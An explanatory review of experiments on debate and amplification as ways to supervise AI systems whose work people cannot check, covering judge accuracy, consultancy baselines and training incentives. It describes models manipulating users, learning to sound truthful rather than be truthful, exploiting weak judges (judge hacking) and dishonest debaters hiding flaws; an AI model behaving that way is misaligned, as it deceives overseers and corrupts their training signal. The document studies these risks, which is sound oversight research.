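# What language-model experiments show about the cost and honesty of training by debate and amplification

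## The proposals and the claims that experiments can test

Debate and amplification are methods for training AI systems on work that their human supervisors cannot check themselves. In debate, two models argue against each other before a weaker judge. Amplification splits a hard question into parts that a weaker overseer can handle with a model's help, then trains the model to give the combined answer by itself. Researchers at OpenAI published both methods in 2018, when no language model could debate well enough to be worth judging. Since 2023, several groups have tried versions of them with language models. The results are easy to misread, partly because most of the experiments leave out the training, and partly because a debater can win even when the judge gets the answer wrong.

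### Rewarding work that nobody can check

A model learns from a training signal, which may be a set of examples to copy or a reward for good outputs. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or judge whether a car is driving well. But nobody can reliably tell from a design for a city's transit system whether it is the best one, and waiting ten years to see how the system performs gives a very slow signal. For such tasks, developers tend to use a measurable substitute, such as users' reported satisfaction. A model that is optimized strongly enough for reported satisfaction may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users.

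Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, has the same weakness. People rate outputs, and the developer trains the model to earn high ratings. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one that sounds true, the training teaches the model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising a system that knows more, or can do more, than its supervisors.

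### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose to give the judge help from an opponent. The simplest version runs like this:

1. Two agents receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
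5. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, and each agent learns to maximise its chance of winning.

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes two weeks. All the possible points and counterpoints form an enormous tree, and the debate follows a single path through it. If both agents always pick their strongest reply, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as a novice can tell which of two Go masters is stronger from the score of one game, without understanding the moves.

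A result from complexity theory gives this some backing. In it, the judge is an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows only as a power of the question's length. Alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If one agent can give H evidence x to check, H can answer any question q of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", and these questions make up the class NP. If an opponent can then reply with any y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts". If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, optimal play is enough to answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

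Counting the primes below a very large number is a problem of this kind. Alice states the total and how many fall in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about only a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and his co-authors call this an analogy. The theorem assumes perfect play by agents with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes.

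Debate is a training procedure. One network can play both sides, as in the self-play that produced superhuman Go programs, and a second model trained to predict human verdicts can judge most of the games. After training, the developer can stop the game after step 2 and use the answer. The user then gets no opposing argument and relies on the model having learned in training that honest answers win.

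In 2018 Irving and colleagues could test the idea only without language. They had an image classifier identify a handwritten digit from a few of its pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit in advance and then took turns revealing the six pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. Both players chose their pixels by searching through possible games, without any training.

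### Amplification

Christiano and his co-authors write Amplify^H(X) for a human expert H working with several copies of a model X. Given a question Q, the expert asks X a fixed number of subquestions, one after another, and then composes an answer A. The developer then trains X to produce A directly from Q.

Four processes run side by side. The first has the real expert answer questions with X's help and records every decision the expert makes. The second trains another model, H′, to imitate those decisions, since expert time is scarce. The third has H′ answer questions with X's help in the same way, which produces question-and-answer pairs in bulk, and the fourth trains X on those pairs. X answers at random at first, so the combined system can do only what the expert can do alone. Once X learns those easy answers, the expert can use its help to answer slightly harder questions. X then learns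 these too, and the questions it is trained to answer keep getting harder as it improves. If all goes well, X ends up approximating the answers of an exponentially large team of copies of the expert. The finished model does not have to reason by splitting questions up, because the splitting is used only to generate training data.

Amplification assumes that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than one copy. The gain can be small. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, X can still learn from the combined system. For the transit system, separate copies might estimate costs, look for risks and identify which neighbourhoods would lose service, and the expert would then weigh the findings.

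The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written algorithm split the questions. X learned the tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting algorithm, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The experiments did not test whether people can split up messy real questions, such as those about a transit system, and the paper acknowledges that this remained open.

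Debate and amplification are closely related. In debate an opponent picks the point to examine, while in amplification the overseer picks it. Irving and colleagues note that the proposals also make similar assumptions about people, since debate assumes that lying is harder than arguing against a lie, and amplification assumes that lying is harder than questioning a lie.

### Weaker judges, and a debate with one side missing

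Debate and amplification are meant for systems that are more capable than their supervisors. To get usable results, experimenters need questions whose answers are already known, so they have to handicap the judge.

One handicap is an information gap. Michael and his co-authors asked questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the human judges could not. In each turn a debater could reveal up to 250 characters of the story as certified quotation, so a round exposed at most about 1.8% of a typical story. Because the stories were fiction, general knowledge hardly helped the judges. The other handicap is a capability gap, where the judge sees the same question as the debaters but is a less able model. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used this handicap for mathematics, logic and science questions. A certified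 quotation can supply a fact the judge lacks, but when the judge is less able there may be nothing to quote, and the judge has to follow the reasoning. The proposals are meant for situations closer to this second kind, so success with hidden stories does not automatically carry over to them.

Experimenters compare debate with consultancy, a debate with one side missing, to find out whether the opponent makes a difference. Michael and colleagues gave a single consultant one of two answers to defend, with a 50% chance of it being right, and let the judge ask questions. They meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model argues for falsehoods as readily as for truths. When human experts did the arguing, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy.

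Consultancy is a fairly weak baseline, because half the time the judge hears only the argument for the wrong answer. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) defends a variant of that name, in which the model chooses which answer to argue for. This is closer to real training, where nobody assigns the model a side.

Most of these comparisons use existing models, prompted to play their roles without further training. Some add best-of-N sampling, which generates N arguments and keeps the one a judge scores highest, to imitate training for persuasion with less compute. The theory of debate predicts accurate judgments only when debaters have been trained to convergence, so these tests are indirect evidence about the method.

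### Win rate, judge accuracy and answer accuracy

Win rate is how often a debater or consultant persuades the judge. Judge accuracy is how often the judge picks the correct answer after reading the arguments. Answer accuracy is how often the model's own proposed answer is correct, whatever the judge decides.

Suppose a consultant argues for an assigned answer on each of 100 two-answer questions. The experimenter assigns it the right answer on 50 and the wrong answer on the other 50, and the judge accepts 90% of its claims whether or not they are true.

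| Answer the consultant defends | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Judge picks the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (50 questions) | 45 | 5 | 45 |
| Wrong (50 questions) | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| All 100 | 90 | 10 | 50 |

The consultant's win rate is 90%. Judge accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. Answer accuracy does not apply here, because the consultant did not choose its answers.

Now suppose the model chooses its own answer and is right on 80 of the 100 questions. The same credulous judge accepts 72 of the right answers and rejects 2 of the wrong ones, so judge accuracy rises to 74%, although the judge is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) describe an extreme case, a protocol they call OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the model says. Judge accuracy then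 equals the model's accuracy, so with a truthful enough model OpenTrust scores higher than every real protocol, even though it provides no supervision.

They propose measuring the incentive instead, as the logarithm of the probability the judge gives the true answer when the model argues for it, minus the logarithm of the probability the judge gives the false answer when the model argues for that. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29, so the model does better by arguing for the true answer. For the judge in the table, reading the 90% as a probability, the difference is zero, so training with that judge would give a model no incentive to argue for the truth.

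In a debate between one right and one wrong answer, the judge's accuracy is the win rate of the side defending the right answer. Two copies of the same model always split the wins, so experimenters have to match different debaters against each other to measure persuasiveness.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model by rewarding it for convincing a weaker judge model, with no opponent present. As training continued, the reward kept rising while the share of correct final answers fell. This is judge hacking, in which a model earns more reward by exploiting the judge's errors than by doing the task better. A user of a debate-trained model may see only its answer, so answer accuracy is the measure of what the user gets.

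### Four criteria for a training method

A method could score well on all of these measures and still be too expensive to use, or unsafe once the judge is no longer present. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) assesses training methods on four criteria that distinguish these failures.

Outer alignment concerns whether we would like a model that actually pursued its training objective. High user ratings fail as an objective if a model can earn them by flattery. Inner alignment concerns whether training produces a model that pursues the training objective. A model that has learned to be honest only when it expects a judge to read the transcript is not inner aligned, even if it did well in training.

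The other two criteria concern competition between developers. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the procedure without losing that lead. A method that turned three months of training into three years would presumably fail. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished model can do the jobs people want advanced AI for. Even an honest model fails this criterion if buyers need software and it can't write working code.

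Judge accuracy and the win rates of honest and dishonest debaters are mainly evidence about outer alignment, and answer accuracy is evidence about performance. Inner alignment is harder to test because all of these measurements come from settings where someone is checking.

### The central bet

Irving and colleagues base the case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim whose truth may vary between settings. If it holds, they hope that at equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing its strategy, both will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that ordinary training methods can find such an equilibrium, and that the resulting agents will be about as strong as ones trained with no safety measures.

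Evidence against the bet would include debaters becoming more persuasive while judge accuracy stays flat or falls, a debater defending a known falsehood winning half its debates against an equally strong opponent, or a judge changing sides with every new statement, however long the debate runs. A single lost debate is weaker evidence, since the honest side may just have argued badly. Michael and his co-authors traced 46% of the judges' errors in human debates to mistakes by the honest debater, which more skill should reduce.

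Even skilled honest debaters may not always win. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, ran debates between people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a huge number known to be composite that nobody has factored. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of the claims is false, but reliably saying which would amount to factoring the number. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate, but they could not tell their physics cases apart from honest arguments, and they expect amplification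 to face the same limit. Honesty therefore has to be a winning strategy for debaters with limited computing power, a case the 2018 theorem does not cover. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a later design called prover-estimator debate lets honest debaters win with resources comparable to their opponents', but only under certain stability assumptions.

Most of the experiments assign sides, which makes their results harder to interpret. The original game doesn't require anyone to defend a falsehood. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) also points out that a model assigned the wrong answer is lying only if it believes that answer is wrong. If it believes the wrong answer is right, it may argue just as well as its opponent, and its wins are then weak evidence about how hard it is to lie. Assigning sides can also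 make debate look safer than it is, because developers have usually trained these models to be honest, and a model may defend a known falsehood half-heartedly.

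## Debaters selected for persuasiveness on reading questions (Khan and colleagues, 2024)

If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, judges should get more accurate as debaters get better at winning. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using language models as debaters and both models and people as judges. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. With a lone consultant, more persuasion made the judge less accurate, though that result was due in large part to a judge that believed nearly everything a consultant told it.

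Earlier studies with human debaters had mixed results. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, written by people who knew the text, and the arguments did not help. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and judges did about as well without the arguments as with them. Michael and colleagues got a positive result in 2023 with longer debates, in which judges could ask questions and decide when to stop. Their GPT-4 debaters did no better than consultants. These debaters quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations.

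### A story the judge cannot read

Khan and colleagues kept the hidden-story design. They took their questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading questions about long texts. Crowdworkers wrote the questions after reading a whole text, and other crowdworkers answered them, some with unlimited time and some with only 45 seconds to look at the text. The team selected questions about science-fiction stories that every untimed reader but fewer than half of the timed readers answered correctly. The answers are therefore clear to someone who has read the story but hard to find by skimming. QuALITY offers four answers per question, and the team used only the right one and the wrong one that readers had marked as the best distractor.

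A debate lasts three rounds. In each round, both debaters write up to 150 words at the same time, and neither sees the other's argument until the round is over. Debaters are advised to present a case for their answer in the first round, attack the opponent's case in the second and reply to criticism in the third. Each can plan in a private scratchpad. Their instructions are the same apart from the assigned answer, so neither is told that it is defending a false answer. A consultant gets 300 words per round, so the maximum transcript length is the same as in a debate, and answers the judge's questions between rounds.

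Debaters can put passages from the story in quotation tags. A program checks whether each passage matches the story exactly, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labels it verified or unverified. With the team's first prompts, a model judge gave as much weight to unverified quotations as to verified ones, and it took some work to get it to use the labels. The check covers only the wording, so a debater can still quote a real sentence misleadingly, and the opponent has to find the passage that puts it in context.

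### More persuasive debaters without training

The team made debaters more persuasive mainly through best-of-N sampling, with up to 32 candidate arguments for each turn. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also the main judge, scored each candidate without seeing the story. It read the debate so far, the candidate argument and a stock reply in place of the opponent's next argument: "My answer is the best choice and my opponent is wrong". The score was the probability GPT-4-Turbo gave to the debater's answer.

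In one example, a debater had to argue that the narrator of a story did not see a man named Gorb as a hero. One candidate argument quoted the narrator's refusal to be "bilked" and his curt "Good-by, Mr. Gorb." Another included a line in which the narrator admits he appreciates Gorb's cleverness. The scorer gave the debater's answer a probability of about 99.98% after the first argument and 95% after the second, so the debater used the first.

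The other method was critique-and-refine. A critic with access to the story wrote several comments on a debater's draft, a scoring model picked the most helpful one, and the debater revised the draft. This made debaters more persuasive, but less so than best-of-N did.

The team measured persuasiveness with a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection and revision. Pairs of debaters argued over 291 questions and then swapped sides, so neither gained from having easier answers to defend. The team converted the win rates into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 was rated 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 was rated −60, so the formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win about 76% of their debates. Calculating these ratings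 doesn't require knowing the right answers, so a developer could also select for persuasiveness on questions that no one can answer.

### How accurate the judges were

The main comparison used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 for debaters and consultants alike.

| Judge | No assistance | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |

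The model judge's figures come from 47 questions. On a larger set of 400, debate again beat consultancy with every model judge, and it closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between a judge with no help and one that could read the story.

In the human trial, 21 paid judges made 953 judgments on the same 47 questions. Debate beat consultancy both when judges only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the models between rounds (p = 0.048). The 60% for unassisted people comes from a separate run of 480 judgments on 24 other questions, so the gain over no assistance is measured less exactly than the gain over consultancy. The 89% for readers with the text comes from a broader set of hard QuALITY questions, and Khan and colleagues expected people to score higher on the paper's stricter selection.

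The judges' mistakes suggest how an opponent helps. In 74% of the wrong verdicts in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none cannot tell whether it doesn't exist or the consultant is hiding it. In a debate, the opponent has an incentive to produce it. The most common cause of wrong verdicts in debates, present in 67% of them, was that the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations.

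The benefit seems to come more from having two sides pick evidence than from their rebuttals. When Khan and colleagues let the debaters submit only quotations, the model judge was more accurate than when it also read their arguments. Its accuracy was lowest with arguments and no quotations, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Model judges also did best after one or two rounds, and questioning the debaters did not make human judges more accurate. These results are in some tension with the 2018 theory, in which a weak judge can decide hard questions because the debaters reply to each other.

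### Persuasiveness and accuracy

After the tournament, each debater argued against a copy of itself on 400 fresh questions. The GPT-4-Turbo judge picked the right answer more often when the debaters had higher ratings. Separate ratings for the two sides showed that models were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and that this advantage grew with their overall rating, which helps explain the judge's improvement. If selection had improved both sides equally, debaters would have won more tournament matches without making the judge any more accurate.

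The upward trend also appeared when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same transcripts, so it does not depend on one judge. It was weaker when a different model, GPT-4-Base, selected the arguments for the GPT-4-Turbo judge. The underlying model affected persuasiveness more than argument selection did. Part of the trend may therefore come from more capable models finding better evidence.

The evidence that stronger debaters make judges more accurate is weaker among the strongest debaters. In a further 519 judgments, people were less accurate with two lower-rated debaters, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1, than with GPT-4 debaters. But the two lower-rated debaters gave very similar results, even though their ratings were 139 points apart. Across the trials with GPT-4 models, human accuracy in debates without questioning stayed between 86% and 92%, from an early run with no selection to the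 final one with best-of-16. Each run used different questions, which could hide a modest gain. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) also describes the relationship as ambiguous for debaters at the level of GPT-4. This is a weakness because the case for debate depends on what happens as debaters get stronger.

### The judge that agreed with consultants

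In consultancy, by contrast, judge accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. Selection helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending correct answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

Arnesen and colleagues object that the GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Julian Michael, who worked on both their study and the 2023 human study, called the judge "way too exploitable" in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

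Half of the consultants defend a wrong answer, so a judge that accepts 90% of all claims can be at most 60% accurate, even if every claim it rejects is false. This limit drops as the judge accepts more claims, so accuracy almost inevitably falls as the consultants' win rate rises. A debate judge can't make this error, because agreeing with one debater means rejecting the other.

Some of the 22-point gap between debate and consultancy for the model judge therefore reflects how readily that judge agrees with whoever is talking. Adding an opponent corrects this, but a better-calibrated judge might too, and Arnesen and colleagues later trained one. The objection applies less to the human judges, for whom the gap was 10 points.

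Fleming's *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* found the same tendency in a small rerun without best-of-N selection. It used the team's published code, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and 40 questions per condition. The judge was right on 82.5% of questions with debate and 40% without help. It accepted 39 of 40 claims from consultants arguing for the right answer and 27 of 40 from consultants arguing for the wrong one. That makes consultancy accuracy 65%, although Fleming's table gives an average of 57.5%. The method is sound enough to confirm that debate helps in this setting, but with so few questions the debate figure has a standard error of about 6 points. The rerun does not test the link between persuasiveness and accuracy, because Fleming did not vary the debaters' skill.

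### How far selection can stand in for training

Khan and colleagues regard best-of-N, with the judge scoring the arguments, as a reasonable approximation to a moderate amount of reinforcement learning. Both methods start from arguments the model already produces and make the ones the judge favors more common. The researchers accept that real training could apply much more optimization pressure and produce a wider range of skill.

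Best-of-N is unlikely to find behaviour that the model almost never produces. Suppose one argument in 10,000 uses a trick that fools the judge every time. A batch of 16 will contain such an argument only about 0.16% of the time. Reinforcement learning, however, can reward the trick when it first appears, which makes it more likely in the next batch, and the model may eventually use it constantly. The experiments are therefore decent evidence about mild pressure to persuade, but they would probably miss the judge hacking that is most worrying in a trained debater. The word limit also leaves little room for the long arguments with a hidden flaw that Barnes and Christiano had found in debates between people.

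The models' honesty training also often led debaters arguing for the wrong answer to concede, even when their prompts told them not to. These concessions raised judge accuracy. Khan and colleagues rewrote the prompts to make concessions rarer and selected them by win rate, because selecting by judge accuracy would have favoured debaters who gave up. They still consider it unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

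The positive results also depend on hiding the story from the judge. In earlier trials, the team had GPT-4 both debate and judge questions from ten standard test sets, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat the best ordinary prompting method on only one, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. The team also tried a weaker judge, Claude 2, with GPT-4 as the debaters. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Claude 2 did no better with the debates than without them. The researchers suspected it was too weak to weigh the arguments properly. They also noted that a judge that can see the whole question may ignore the debate and rely on its own knowledge, which a judge that has never seen the story can't do.

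## The same test on mathematics, code and science questions (Kenton and colleagues, 2024)

Khan and colleagues ran only a side experiment on questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested such questions on a much larger scale, mostly with judges weaker than the debaters. Debate again beat consultancy. But judges who could see everything the debaters saw did little or no better with debate than on their own.

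### Nine tasks and four judges

The team turned nine existing test sets into questions with one right and one wrong answer, and sampled 128 questions from each. In three of the sets, QuALITY, BoolQ and a version of GPQA, the debaters can quote a text that the judge cannot see. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. GPQA has very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and the hidden text is an expert's explanation of the right answer.

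Nothing is hidden in the other six sets. The team used GPQA again without the explanations, along with MMLU and TruthfulQA. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and the two answers to each are short programs, only one of which computes the right number. PrOntoQA is a set of logic puzzles whose answers are chains of reasoning. The team made the wrong answer by swapping "is" and "is not". MMMU has college-level questions that include images.

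Gemini Pro 1.5 played every debater and consultant in the main comparison. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Debates followed the three-round format that Khan and colleagues used, but each debater wrote only four candidate arguments per turn, and Gemini Pro 1.5 picked the most persuasive one. Each judge also answered the questions without help.

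### Debate compared with no help

The table shows how judges did with a debate, compared with answering alone and without the article.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden, text only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the image questions, and debate made no significant difference on them (p = 0.11). On the article tasks, every judge did best when it could read the article.

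Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini Pro 1.5 was as capable as the debaters, so its results provide little evidence about supervising a stronger model. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are therefore the most informative judges, and they benefited little or not at all from debate.

Debate beat consultancy on both kinds of text task. But on tasks where nothing was hidden, the judge did about as well alone as with debate. Debate's lead over consultancy on those tasks is a much weaker result than a lead over the unaided judge would be, because most of it must come from consultants persuading the judge to give wrong answers to questions it would have got right alone.

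The transcripts suggest that the judges limited debate's performance more than the debaters did. The team examined 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 about logic puzzles, the judge made its own logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's reasoning. A more skilful honest debater would not help much if the judge can't use a correct objection. The other 12 were about TruthfulQA questions, and in six of them the question was ambiguous enough for the dishonest debater to reinterpret it.

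Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either lowered its accuracy or had no clear effect, perhaps because a weak judge followed its own reasoning and disregarded better reasoning from the debaters.

The link between persuasiveness and accuracy was also weaker than on QuALITY. The team rated five debaters in a tournament of single-round debates. On the article tasks, judges were more accurate with higher-rated debaters. On the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, the debaters' ratings differed less and the judge's accuracy hardly changed. All five debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer, which supports the claim that lying is harder. This advantage did not clearly grow with a debater's rating, however. Picking the best of four arguments seemed to raise a debater's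 rating without significantly improving judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign, because this kind of selection is meant to stand in for training.

### When the model chooses its side

A model that chooses which answer to defend may still choose a wrong one by mistake. The team therefore also studied open consultancy and introduced open debate, in which a protagonist argues for the answer it prefers and an antagonist has to argue for the other. Gemini Pro 1.5 preferred the right answer on 88% of the article questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions.

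In open consultancy, judges accepted the consultant's answer about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they rejected many more of the protagonist's wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. Since the model was usually right, accepting its answers helped accuracy. Judges were more accurate with open consultancy on the article tasks. On the other tasks, weaker judges also did better with open consultancy, while the strongest judge did about equally well with both methods.

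Accuracy is misleading here, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model is right on 84 of 100 questions. A consultancy judge that accepts 90% of its answers, right or wrong, gives the correct verdict on about 77 questions. A debate judge that accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones gives the correct verdict on about 75. The consultancy judge is slightly more accurate, but training on its verdicts would reward wrong answers at the same rate as right ones. Training on the debate judge's verdicts would reward right answers at a rate 30 percentage points higher than wrong ones.

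This is probably the study's best evidence for debate as a source of rewards, though it has limits. The researchers asked Gemini Pro 1.5 each question directly, then selected the existing transcripts in which the assigned answer matched its reply, so no model chose a side. The questions the model gets wrong are also likely to be harder than average, which makes its errors harder for any judge to catch.

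### Training the judge

Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judges had too little practice at the task, because developers train and test models largely on answering questions directly. They suggested fine-tuning the judges, which means training them further on examples of judging debates.

George and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, did this with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that covers subjects such as mathematics, chemistry, law and history. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet pick the most plausible of the nine wrong answers to each question, and GPT-4o then argued both for that answer and for the right one. The judges trained on 500 debates labeled with the correct answers. For comparison, "blind" judges trained on the same questions and answers without the debates. Both groups then answered 1,000 test questions.

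| What the judge reads | GPT-3.5 judge | GPT-4o mini judge |
|---|---|---|
| No debate (blind judge) | 69.2% | 73.0% |
| Debate between copies of the judge's own base model | 69.75% | 77.65% |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4o | 73.15% | 79.25% |
| The same, with the best of four arguments per turn | 75.2% | 79.75% |

So a weaker judge can benefit from debate even when there is no hidden text. The training was necessary, because an untrained GPT-3.5 judge did worse than the blind judge whichever debaters it read. Nearly all of GPT-3.5's gain required stronger debaters. GPT-4o mini, however, gained about three-quarters as much from debates between copies of its own base model as from GPT-4o debates (without best-of-four), so much of its improvement may come from having arguments to read, and only a small part from the debaters' greater ability.

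The result also looks fragile. Judges trained on debates from models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o showed no benefit, and George and colleagues presume that they learned to ignore the debates. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 judge was more accurate with more persuasive debaters, but a commenter pointed out that it had trained only on GPT-4o debates, so it might do worse with weaker debaters because their arguments were unfamiliar. The researchers replied that the debaters' ratings stay roughly the same with an untrained judge, which only partly answers the objection.

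Fine-tuning a judge also requires questions with known answers. A developer supervising work that nobody can check would have to train the judge on easier questions and hope the skill carried over.

### A critic that is better than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) propose that debate helps an untrained judge only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks what the critic says.

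In their version of debate, a proposer writes a solution to a problem. A critic reads it and says whether it agrees and why, unlike the antagonist in open debate, who must object even to a right answer. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. The comparison is open consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

The problems were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A programming solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. For each puzzle, the solver has to work out a rule from examples and produce a grid that matches the answer exactly. The judge could see the problem and the solution, so its only limitation was its ability.

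The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For "correct", precision is the share of those verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge that accepts every solution is 60.8% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.378 because its F1 for "incorrect" is 0.

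The last column below, from a review of sampled transcripts, gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the solution itself. The first figure is for consultancy and the second is for debate. The number in an open model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters.

| Problems | Debaters | Judge | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Judge checked the solution |
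|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.692 | 0.833 | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.766 | 0.906 | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.777 | 0.791 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.741 | 0.739 | 67% → 53% |

Debate gave a significant improvement in the top three pairings and none in the bottom two. Where it helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected barely changed. In training, accepting a wrong solution does more damage than rejecting a right one, because it rewards the model for flawed work.

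In the two pairings without a gain, the critic had little to add because it classified solutions about as well as the judge did when reading the solution alone. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. These judges also tended to summarize the critic's opinion without testing it. In all five pairings, the debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that difference does not predict where debate works.

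Changing the judge gives more direct support for the explanation. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 in consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 in debate. The critic's ability seems to limit the debate score to a level that the weaker judge had already reached with the critic's help.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the critic's advantage from the models' general ability. They also do not claim that this advantage explains debates with assigned sides. Such a claim would be hard to reconcile with George and colleagues' GPT-4o mini result, because that judge gained from debates between models no stronger than itself.

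### The critic's first message

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the judges in the three successful pairings gave the same verdict on 94–99% of problems. Judges can therefore label answers from a single critique, which takes less computation than a full debate. Adding a second consultant with its own solution, which takes more computation, did not produce the same benefit in the two Qwen pairings on code.

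As on QuALITY, the debaters' replies to each other added little. They might still matter in training, where debaters could learn to use them better, but this experiment included no training.

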